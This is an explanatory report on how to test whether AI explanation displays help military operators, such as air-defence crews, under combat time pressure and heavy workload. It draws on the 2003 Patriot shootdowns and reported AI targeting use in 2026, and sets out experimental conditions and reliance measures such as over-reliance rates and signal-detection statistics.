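# Testing whether AI explanations help operators under combat conditions and heavy workload

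## Explanation tools and the conditions in which operators use them

An explanation tool is any display or text that shows an operator why an AI system gave its advice, or how far to rely on it. The operator is the person who uses the system during a task and decides whether to act on its advice. Armed forces now use AI systems to label objects in imagery, rank possible targets, plan supply and warn aircrew of threats. Many of these systems use neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through millions of small calculations that nobody can follow by eye. Without an explanation, an operator who sees only the output has little basis for deciding whether to believe it.

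Researchers have mostly tested explanation tools on volunteers who had one easy task, plenty of time and nothing at stake. A military operator may have only seconds, several other tasks and lives at stake, so a tool that helps volunteers may not help the operator, or may get in the way.

In air defence, for example, a radar follows each moving object within its range and displays it as a track. A track-identification aid labels every track as hostile or not hostile, and the operator accepts or rejects the label. An operator who judges wrongly may let through a hostile object that destroys the post, or fire on a friendly aircraft and kill its crew.

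### What the tools show

Designers have tried many forms of explanation. Six are common, given here with an invented military instance of each.

| Content | Military instance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted features: the parts of the input that weighed most in the advice | An imagery aid outlines the turret and gun barrel that led it to label a vehicle as a tank |
| Similar past cases | The track-identification aid sets three recorded tracks of like speed and height beside a new one, with what each turned out to be |
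| Stated reasons | A route planner lists a known minefield and a weak bridge as its grounds for avoiding a road |
| Confidence | A sonar aid attaches a probability of 70% to the label "merchant ship" |
| Predicted consequences | A drone-allocation aid shows the arrival time and remaining fuel for each aircraft it could send |
| Generated text | An analyst asks a language model why it ranked one site first, and the model writes a paragraph in reply |

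Working displays often combine several of these. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid recommended one. Its fuller display showed how it made its calculation, which environmental factors it included, and how those factors would affect each plan. About half the participants also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

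Forms of explanation differ in how long an operator needs to take them in. An operator can take in an outline around a turret at a glance. A 60-word paragraph takes 15 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, and the operator still has to judge whether it is true. If a language model generates the text, it can also give a plausible reason that played no part in producing the advice.

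### Levels of explanation and situation awareness

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, sort explanations by the question each one answers. They base the categories on situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) uses Endsley's 1995 definition, in which these parts are three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. An air-defence operator reaches all three when she sees a track descending towards her position, recognises it as an airliner on a published route, and expects it to turn away within the minute.

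SAFE-AI applies the same three levels to the AI system. A level 1 explanation covers what the system did or decided. Level 2 adds why, and how the decision serves the system's goals. Level 3 covers what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would have to change for it to reach another result. For a track labelled hostile, level 1 is the label and the radar data that went into it. Level 2 might be the steep descent and missing transponder reply that produced the label. Level 3 might be that a valid reply to the next query would reverse the label.

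The situation-awareness-based transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, looks much like Sanneman and Shah's later framework. Transparency here means how much a display reveals of an automated system's state, reasons and predictions. The first tier covers the system's goals and intent, the second adds the reasoning behind its advice, and the third adds the outcomes it projects. Chen and colleagues start with the machine's attributes and ask which to reveal, whereas Sanneman and Shah start with what the person needs to know. Sanneman and Shah also move the system's goals from level 1 to level 2, because goals help explain why the system acted.

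Anyone who judges a test should therefore check the words and symbols on the screen, not only the level number. The uninhabited-vehicle experiment compared a display at roughly level 1 of Chen's model with one that had all three levels. The second display added both reasons and projections, so the comparison can't show which of them caused any difference in results.

An explanation can only support the part of an operator's situation awareness that concerns the AI system. The operator may understand why the aid labelled a track hostile and still not know that a friendly patrol is due back from that direction. Sanneman and Shah also warn that excess or irrelevant information can lower performance by confusing people or adding to their workload, so a display with more levels is not necessarily better.

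### Reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance means acting on the AI's advice, so it is seen in an operator's behaviour rather than in answers to a trust questionnaire. People may rely on an aid they distrust because they lack the skill to do the task by hand, or check one they trust because the decision is dangerous.

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Many human-factors papers, including *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, call these misuse and disuse. An operator who fires on a returning friendly jet because the track-identification aid labeled it hostile has over-relied on the aid. An operator who waits too long for a second opinion after the aid correctly labels a missile hostile has under-relied on it. An explanation tool is worth using if it reduces the harm from one of these errors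 by more than it increases the harm from the other. A tool that makes people more willing to accept all advice will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

### Workload, time pressure and stakes

Workload is the total mental demand that current tasks place on the operator. Time pressure means the operator has less time for a decision than they would choose to take. Stakes are how large a loss a wrong decision would cause and who would bear it.

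Workload, time pressure and stakes can each be high while the other two are low. A student on a staff course who has all day to reconcile ammunition, fuel and road capacity for forty units has a heavy workload but little time pressure, and only a grade is at stake. A recruit who has two seconds to name an aircraft from a flash card is under time pressure, but the card is her only task and a mistake has no consequences. A commander who has a week to consider one planned strike near a hospital faces very high stakes, but with a light workload and little time pressure.

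Time pressure depends on the person. In the uninhabited-vehicle experiment, participants had at most 25 seconds for each decision, which put pressure only on those who would otherwise have taken longer. An expert and a novice with the same time limit may therefore be under different amounts of pressure.

Combat tends to increase time pressure, competing tasks and stakes all at once. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. No AI was involved, and O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel on a ship within range of enemy aircraft. Testers still have reason to separate the three conditions, because each could affect an operator's use of an explanation differently. A short deadline may leave no time to read the explanation, and a second task may draw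 the operator's eyes away from it. High stakes might make an operator check the reasons more carefully, or make her more willing to defer to the machine.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In an early case of operators trusting an automated classification, a US Patriot air-defence missile battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait, and both men aboard died. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide. They were fully trained, but the training had concentrated on generic threats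 and had not taught them to spot false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a label, one check that seemed to confirm it, a minute to decide, and reason to think they would die if they waited. A track symbol is level 1 information because it gives the classification but not the reasons for it. An inquiry cannot establish afterwards whether a line of reasons beside the symbol would have made the crew hold fire, but an experiment could give trained crews a comparable choice.

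### Military use of AI decision aids in 2025 and 2026

Most of the public record for these years is American, and it covers headquarters more than gun positions or cockpits. The main system it describes is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines imagery, sensor reports and intelligence on a digital map. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it can generate options for striking an observed threat, and users can ask it questions in ordinary language. By March 2026 every US combatant command, the regional headquarters that run operations, was using it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that a 20-person team in one army corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

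Several officials have spoken on the record about the use of AI in the war against Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said on 11 March that AI tools were cutting processes that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name the tools. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told the Senate that AI had cut the time to pass threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, with people supervising the process instead of handling every step. Military Times' *AI tool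 has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026) reports his remarks and also records the loss of three F-15s to friendly fire over Kuwait, without saying whether any AI aid played a part. These accounts are firm evidence that the systems were in use, but the speeds are the claims of commanders and programme heads, and no outside body has published a check on them.

Headquarters also used AI for work other than targeting. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical staff built these prototypes during the war with US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. Collins (2026) reported in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that two vendors' systems produced over 6,000 ranked solutions to 20 problems in an hour during US Air Force experiments in 2025. That is an average of 300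 solutions per problem, far too many for anyone to read the reasons for each. In an example closer to track identification, Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon sought AI in September 2026 to reduce confusion in missile defence.

The evidence for other uses comes from press reports. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, AI has reportedly been used to recommend, locate and rank targets in Iran, and even to assess whether a strike would be legal. The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise says that reports indicate Anthropic's language model Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, but that the Pentagon has not described this use.

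The most serious allegation concerns the first day of the Iran war, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They said that the intelligence database still listed the site as a military compound, and that planners used Maven to do in several minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. They also said that some staff relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag stale information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) notes that no reporting shows an AI system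 choosing the school on its own. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November 2026, as O'Connor notes.

If the officials are right, Minab also shows a limit of AI explanations. A display that justified the recommendation by citing the site's military classification would have repeated the mistake and made it seem authoritative. Showing when someone last verified that classification would at least have given a reviewer a reason to check it again.

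None of these accounts records how long an operator had for one recommendation, or what else that operator was doing. The pace of the campaign is a poor substitute, because many teams worked in parallel and some targets had been on file for years. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or about one every four minutes around the clock. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", but gave no number. A tester who wants a realistic deadline will have to get it from the units.

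### The case for explanations, and the case against

Programs that explain themselves predate the military's use of neural networks. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes rule-based systems of the 1970s and 1980s whose builders wanted them to state their own goals and strategies. The term "explainable AI" is usually traced to van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, who in 2004 described Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training system in which a student commanded a simulated infantry company. In the review after the exercise, when the fighting was over and there was time to listen, the student could question the computer-controlled soldiers about what they had done and why.

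The military argument for explanations has since widened. Gunning and Aha, writing for the Pentagon's research agency in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, argue that users must understand AI systems to trust them appropriately and manage them well. Their example is an intelligence analyst whose software raises many false alarms and who must decide which findings to report and which to pursue. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, who wrote the overview for The Washington Institute, draws a similar lesson from Iran, that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), Jeff Druce of Charles River Analytics, a contractor that develops explanation tools, says that explanations in his team's user studies improved people's understanding of an AI agent, their choice of when to deploy it and their trust in it. The published interview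 does not give the number of participants or the time they had, so readers cannot tell from it whether the benefit would persist in combat.

The contrary view is that a busy operator cannot use an explanation, however good it is. Forces buy these aids for speed, and reading explanations slows operators down. An operator without time to read the reasons may trust the advice simply because reasons are given. Some evidence supports this worry. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two earlier experiments in which more transparency made people more inclined to agree with the aid, and a third in which it made them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Yet the same paper also cites reviews in which transparency was associated with more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher perceived workload, which counts against a simple version of the objection.

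Much of the disagreement depends on what the operator would do without the tool. Suppose the air-defence operator always checks a track's height and speed history on another screen before accepting a label. A display that puts the decisive part of that history beside the label saves her work, and she may decide faster and better. If the pace has already forced her to stop checking, the same display is one more thing to read, and she will probably ignore it or take it as reassurance.

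## Deciding what the explanation should improve, and compared with what

An experiment can show whether displaying an AI aid's reasons beside its label saves an air-defence operator work or only gives her more to read. Testers need to state beforehand what the explanation should improve, by how much, and compared with what, because almost any result would seem to support the claim that "the explanation helps". For example, an experiment could disprove the claim that crews who see the aid's reasons will accept fewer wrong labels than crews who see only the label.

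### Four claims about explanations

People who say that an explanation tool helps may mean any of four things:

- Liking: operators find the explanation satisfying or useful, or say that they trust the system more.
- Understanding: operators can describe how the system works or predict what it will do.
- Reliance: operators accept right advice and reject wrong advice more often.
- Results: the unit does better at its mission, for instance by stopping more hostile aircraft and firing on fewer friendly ones.

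Evidence that an explanation improves one of these does not show that it improves the next. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked online volunteers whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI gave advice and explained it either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar plates. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient list, and they also trusted it more. Yet when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient list and 63% of the time with the similar plates. A designer who went by preference would therefore have chosen the explanation with which people caught fewer of the AI's errors.

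Testing people's understanding of the AI didn't show which explanation was better for catching errors either. In a separate experiment, 183 volunteers predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and they were right 64% of the time with either explanation. Their preference was also reversed, with 62% favouring the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people talked through the food decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task. Asking operators to talk through each decision may therefore change the behaviour being tested.

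Two later experiments compared actionable explanations with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who received actionable explanations scored higher on puzzles but did not report significantly more satisfaction. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports the same pattern, and performance was no better with placebic explanations than with none. Satisfaction is still a common measure. CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, suggests in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) judging explanations by their perceived quality and by users' satisfaction, trust and understanding. A track-identification aid could score well on all of these while its operators kept accepting wrong labels.

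Better reliance may not bring better results either. Suppose an explanation helps an operator catch one more wrong label an hour but adds three seconds to her work on every track. In a raid of ten tracks, she reaches the last one about half a minute late, and that may be the one that matters. Mission results are also hard to interpret alone, because they depend on the missiles, the rest of the crew and luck. To credit the explanation with a better result, a tester needs to show that reliance changed too.

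### Five conditions to compare

A full test has five conditions, with operators assigned to them at random.

| Condition | Comparison | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None: this is the baseline | How well operators do unaided |
| Advice only | With no AI | The advice |
| Advice with explanation | With advice only | Everything the explanation adds, including the time it takes |
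| Advice with an uninformative explanation of equal length | With the real explanation | The content of the explanation |
| | With advice only | The presence of extra text and the delay from reading it |
| Explanation on request | With an explanation that is always on screen | Letting operators decide when the reading is worth the time |

Leaving out the advice-only condition can make an explanation seem far more helpful than it is. In the food experiment, volunteers were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with advice only and 74% with advice and an explanation. Comparing only the first and last figures shows a gain of 28 percentage points, but advice alone accounts for 22 of them. The remaining six are uncertain because the advice-only group had only 19 people.

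Comparing against an uninformative explanation can change the conclusion just as much. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had weighed most in the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so the choice of words may have added little. Perhaps any highlighting made people follow the AI more often, which helped because people are poor at spotting fake reviews. Following the AI more often would do harm wherever it was wrong.

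Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a similar control with language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' stated confidence, and the control showed that this rise came from the presence of text rather than its content. Testers can't infer from these results how a crew would behave, but the design is still worth copying, including a precaution from the first experiment, in which every model given a written explanation also received the figures it described. Otherwise the explanation might have helped only by passing on data that the comparison group lacked.

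The same problem arises with radar tracks. If the explanation mentions a missing transponder reply and the advice-only group can't see transponder replies, any gain may come from that extra information alone. Adding transponder replies to everyone's display might work just as well as the explanation and cost less.

An uninformative explanation should be true, match the real one in length, position and style, and give the operator no information beyond the label. It can still affect the operator in two ways, through the presence of text and through the time spent reading it. A tester who needs to separate these effects can add a group that sees the label followed by a blank pause.

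When explanations are available on request, operators will tend to ask for them on the hardest tracks, so their decisions may look worse when they open the explanation than when they don't. The fair comparison is between whole groups of operators over all their tracks, whether or not they opened the explanation.

### When an explanation can add anything

An explanation can improve a decision only if it carries information about the case or the advice that the operator lacks, or can't extract in time. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this with decision theory. Let *s* be the true state (hostile or not), *a* the action (fire or hold) and *u*(*a*, *s*) the value of taking that action in that state. An ideal decision-maker knows how often each piece of information goes with each state, and always takes the action with the highest expected value. With information *V*, her average score is:

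R(*V*) = average over all values *v* of [ the highest expected *u*(*a*, *s*), given *v*, that any action offers ]

Now let *X* be the data on the case, *Y* the AI's advice and *Z* the explanation. The system computes *Z* from *X* and *Y*, so anyone who has both could in principle compute *Z* herself. The explanation therefore adds nothing to the ideal decision-maker's score:

R(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = R(*X*, *Y*)

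The proof uses a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal cannot make it more informative.

Real operators fall short of this ideal, so an explanation can help them. An operator may see only part of *X*, or see all of it but lack the time to combine it. She may also not know how far to trust the aid. If she has no idea how the data, the advice and the truth are related, she cannot judge either the advice or the reasons for it. She needs something more direct, such as the probability that the label is right.

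The theorem also lets a tester check how much room there is to improve before building an explanation. Suppose 80 of every 100 tracks are not hostile, so an operator who called every track "not hostile" would be right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the best possible use of all the data would score 95%, and that crews in a pilot run already score 93% with the AI's advice alone. An explanation drawn from the same data can then add at most two points, however well its designers present it. The best possible score is higher if operators know things that the AI does not, such as when a friendly patrol is due back, so the estimate has to include that knowledge.

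Guo and colleagues applied this reasoning to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that participants weren't already using, and none changed average accuracy by more than about two points. Anyone who had done the calculation before the study would have predicted this disappointing result.

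*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when such a gap exists. In the experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. One version of the AI used two features that the experimenters had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. With that AI's advice alone, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points. Adding a standard display of how much each feature had moved the AI's estimate did no better, at 5.88 points. When the display also highlighted the features that gave the AI information people had missed, the error fell by 6.94 points. Pointing people to the information they lacked therefore added only about one point, in an unhurried task designed to contain the gap.

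### Three levels of evaluation

Tests also differ in how closely they resemble the real job. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task or a realistic part of it, such as a trained crew identifying tracks in an air-defence simulator. It gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend adding explanations written by people as another baseline. If a veteran operator's own reasons don't help the crew either, the problem may be the format or the available time, which a better algorithm won't fix.

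Human-grounded evaluation uses people, often without special training, on a simplified task. For example, students might sort moving dots into two classes by speed and height. This method suits general questions, such as which format people can absorb under a severe time limit, as long as the simplified task keeps the essential parts of the real one. To test a claim about reliance, participants must still decide whether to accept advice. The food experiments show that asking them to predict the AI's output instead can give misleading results.

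Functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in an explanation. It is useful for early versions of a tool, for cases where human trials would be unethical, and for refining a type of explanation that has already worked with people. For example, if an explanation implies that a valid transponder reply would reverse a label, a developer could check by computer whether it would. That check can expose a false explanation, but it can't show that a true one will help anyone.

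A more realistic setting does not change what a study's measures can show. A crew that fills in a satisfaction form after a day in an excellent simulator provides evidence about whether it liked the explanation. An experiment in which students sort dots can provide evidence about reliance, but only for students doing that task.

### Finding the decision that needs explaining

Before choosing a claim to test, testers need to know which decision the explanation is for. Cognitive task analysis can help them identify it, using mostly interviews and observation to find out what experienced people notice, decide and find difficult in their work. In *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) used earlier analyses of this kind to list the key decisions that pilots of future US Army helicopters will face. They recommend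 settling the evaluation questions and study design, then writing realistic scenarios that include difficult and unusual cases, and choosing several complementary measures.

Roth and colleagues also note that experts often decide without comparing options. They may recognise that a situation resembles one they remember, check that the old solution would work, and act. A similar past case might help such an operator more than a ranked list of reasons, but this is a guess that the test would have to check.

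Work with the US Coast Guard shows how such research can redirect a project. *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula and colleagues, 2024) studied watchstanders in Boston, who take distress calls and coordinate rescues. After interviews, observation and a simulated rescue, the watchstanders voted for automatic data entry, because filling in several record systems took so much of their time. An outsider might have expected them to want help deciding where to search. The watchstanders then drew storyboards of the AI doing a task well and doing it badly.

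The explanation therefore had to help watchstanders decide whether to accept an entry that the AI had filled in. The prototype linked each suggested answer to its source in the call and underlined doubtful transcription, such as "no, ours" where the caller had said "no oars". Watchstanders liked being able to check the source, but suggested removing the live transcript during incoming calls to reduce distraction and bias. Haque and colleagues left the test of effectiveness to future work, so their results are evidence that watchstanders liked this feature, but not of how it affected their reliance on the AI.

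The same interviews should cover time, expertise and stakes. CERRE holds that all three affect whether a person needs an explanation of a particular output and what form it should take.

### Setting up the track-identification example

Suppose we learn from interviews with air-defence crews that operators stop checking their second screen when they are busy. That screen shows transponder replies and airline routes, while the main screen shows each track's position, height and speed. The explanation should then show the operator the transponder and route information before she accepts or rejects the aid's label.

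All five groups keep both screens. For a track that the aid labels hostile, they see the following.

| Condition | What appears beside the track |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing: the operator classifies the track herself |
| Advice only | "Hostile" |
| Advice with explanation | "Hostile", then "Steep descent; no transponder reply; off airline route" |
| Advice with uninformative explanation | "Hostile", then "Radar data match the aid's stored hostile profile" |
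| Explanation on request | "Hostile", and a key that brings up the real reasons |

Both lines of text are eight words long. The uninformative one is true of every track that the aid labels hostile.

The main outcome is over-reliance, the share of wrong labels that operators accept. The main comparison is between advice with explanation and advice only. Suppose operators with advice only accept 40% of wrong labels in a pilot run, and the tester decides that the smallest worthwhile improvement is a drop of ten percentage points, to 30%.

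An explanation that makes operators slightly more suspicious of every label could cancel that improvement. If the aid is wrong on 100 of 1,000 tracks, a ten-point fall in over-reliance prevents ten wrong decisions. But the aid is right on the other 900, where each one-point rise in under-reliance adds nine wrong decisions. The tester therefore also requires the total number of wrong decisions to fall, at the error rate expected of the aid in service.

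The explanation may add at most two seconds per track to the median response time, compared with advice only. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 600 metres in that time, and the unit would have to confirm that it can spare the distance. Eight words take about two seconds to read at an ordinary speed, which leaves no time to think about them. The tool will meet the limit only if operators take in the line at a glance or save time by not turning to the second screen.

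Finally, the tester writes down which of the aid's errors the explanation could expose. If a friendly jet returns with a broken transponder, "no transponder reply" may remind an operator who knows the patrol schedule that a fault could explain the missing reply. If the radar has swapped the data of two aircraft, the reasons will look sound even though the label is wrong. The scenarios should include both kinds of error, with a prediction that over-reliance will fall for the first and stay the same for the second. If it falls equally for both, operators have probably become warier of the aid in general, and the reasons given may have had little effect.

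## Measuring reliance, understanding, workload and results

Operators can err by following the aid's bad advice or by rejecting its good advice. A test that counts only the first error may make operators who are generally wary of the aid seem better at telling good advice from bad, and a test that counts only the second may do the same for operators who generally agree with it.

### Accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance

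Suppose two groups of air-defence operators work through the same 200 tracks, which are harder than those in the pilot run. The aid labels 160 tracks correctly and 40 wrongly. One group sees only the labels, and the other also sees the reasons for them. The table gives average counts per operator, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance as the cause of differences between them.

| Group and response | Aid right (160 tracks) | Aid wrong (40 tracks) |
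|---|---|---|
| Advice only: accepted | 150 | 24 |
| Advice only: rejected | 10 | 16 |
| Advice with explanation: accepted | 154 | 28 |
| Advice with explanation: rejected | 6 | 12 |

Accuracy is the share of tracks that the operator classifies correctly. With only two possible labels, she is correct when she accepts a right label or rejects a wrong one. That makes 150 + 16 = 166 tracks with advice only and 154 + 12 = 166 with explanations, or 83% both times. Anyone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

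The error rates lead to a different conclusion:

over-reliance rate = wrong labels accepted ÷ all wrong labels

under-reliance rate = right labels rejected ÷ all right labels

Over-reliance rises from 24 in 40 (60%) to 28 in 40 (70%), while under-reliance falls from 10 in 160 (6%) to 6 in 160 (4%). The two groups are equally accurate because the four additional over-reliance errors offset the four fewer under-reliance errors, but this holds only because the aid is wrong on a fifth of these tracks. If the aid had a different error rate, the same acceptance rates would give the two groups different accuracies.

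A tester needs the rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance, but many researchers publish only one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments with AI advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Eight also measured the agreement fraction, which is how often people's final decisions match the advice. In the example it rises from 87% to 91%, but a tester can't tell from that figure alone whether the extra agreement was justified.

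### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed partly to study radar operators, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes. It assumes that each label seems more or less plausible to the operator, and that she accepts every label above some threshold of plausibility. Right labels seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong labels. The criterion, *c*, is the position of her threshold, and a negative value means that she leans towards accepting.

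If *H* is the share of right labels that she accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0 and a share of 60% gives 0.25. With advice only, *H* is 150/160 and *F* is 24/40, so d′ = 1.53 − 0.25 = 1.28 and *c* = −0.89. With explanations, d′ = 1.78 − 0.52 = 1.26 and *c* = −1.15. The explanation made operators more willing to accept labels but no better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones.

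An explanation that helped operators tell right labels from wrong ones would raise d′. If the second group had accepted 154 right labels but only 16 wrong ones, its d′ would have been 2.03 and its accuracy 89%.

Leaning towards acceptance isn't a fault in itself, because most of the labels are right. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy is

best *c* = ln(wrong labels ÷ right labels) ÷ d′ = ln(40/160) ÷ 1.28 = −1.08

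The advice-only group was slightly too reluctant to accept labels and the explanation group slightly too ready, which is why their accuracy was the same. If accepting a wrong label does five times the harm of rejecting a right one, the 40 in the formula becomes 200 and the best threshold moves to +0.17. Both groups would then be accepting labels far too readily, and the explanation would have made this worse.

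These formulas assume that plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong labels. They also fail when an operator accepts every right label, because z(100%) is infinite. A common fix is to add a half to each count and one to each total. A more serious limit is that estimating d′ requires a fair number of wrong labels per operator. It also combines errors with different consequences, so the tester should calculate it separately for "hostile" and "not hostile" labels where there are enough data.

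### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

An operator who accepts a wrong label might have made the same mistake without the aid. To find out whether the advice changed her mind, many researchers ask for a decision before showing the advice and another one afterwards. Two measures, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues, use only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ:

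relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose operators in the example first classify each track alone, and are right on 120 of the 160 tracks the aid labels correctly and 24 of the 40 it labels wrongly. Assume also that they never change an answer the aid agrees with, and that their final decisions match the table. With advice only, they switch to the right answer on 30 of the 40 tracks where the aid could correct them, so relative AI reliance is 75%. They keep their own right answer on 16 of the 24 tracks where the aid is wrong and they were right, so relative self-reliance is 67%. With explanations, relative AI reliance rises to 85% (34 of 40) and relative self-reliance falls to 50% (12 of 24).

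This shows how many of the accepted errors the advice caused, which the over-reliance rate does not. Advice-only operators accepted 24 wrong labels, but 16 matched mistakes they had already made, so the advice caused only eight. With explanations, it caused 12. However, the two measures exclude the 16 shared mistakes, some of which a good explanation might have exposed.

Asking operators to classify a track themselves before they see the AI's label is a problem in combat conditions. An operator who has ten seconds for a track and spends four on her own classification has only six left for the label and its reasons. Committing to an answer first also changes how she treats the advice. Designers use this step to reduce over-reliance because it makes people think for themselves, but some people may cling to an answer once they have given it. A crew tested this way is not doing its normal job,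 yet 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used a procedure like this.

Testers have several ways around it:

- Use the no-AI group as the baseline. If it gets 24 of the 40 wrongly labelled tracks right, against 16 with advice only and 12 with explanations, wrong advice cost eight and 12 correct decisions. This works for groups but can't identify which operator changed her mind.
- Have the same operators classify disguised copies of the tracks without the aid, in another session. This gives a baseline for each person, at the cost of more simulator time.
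- Ask for a first decision on a random fifth of the tracks, and compare acceptance on those with acceptance on the rest. The difference shows how much the question itself alters behaviour.

For the main result under time pressure, over-reliance, under-reliance, d′ and *c* are the safer choice, since all four need only the final decision.

### The measures in use

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) applied the relative measures to 306 people who judged loan applications. For each of ten applications, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and decided again. The control group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard or a chat assistant. The table leaves out a fifth group, which used a variant of the scripted chat.

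| Measure | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but agreement with the AI rose in every group that received explanations. Only the scripted chat significantly raised relative AI reliance compared with the control group, while every form of explanation lowered relative self-reliance. When the advice was wrong, people with the language model kept a correct first answer only about one time in nine. They also took nearly three times as long as the control group.

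The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The AI was right on 70% of the applications, so each person saw only three wrong recommendations, and an individual's relative self-reliance was calculated from at most three decisions. The standard deviation in the control group was 46 percentage points.

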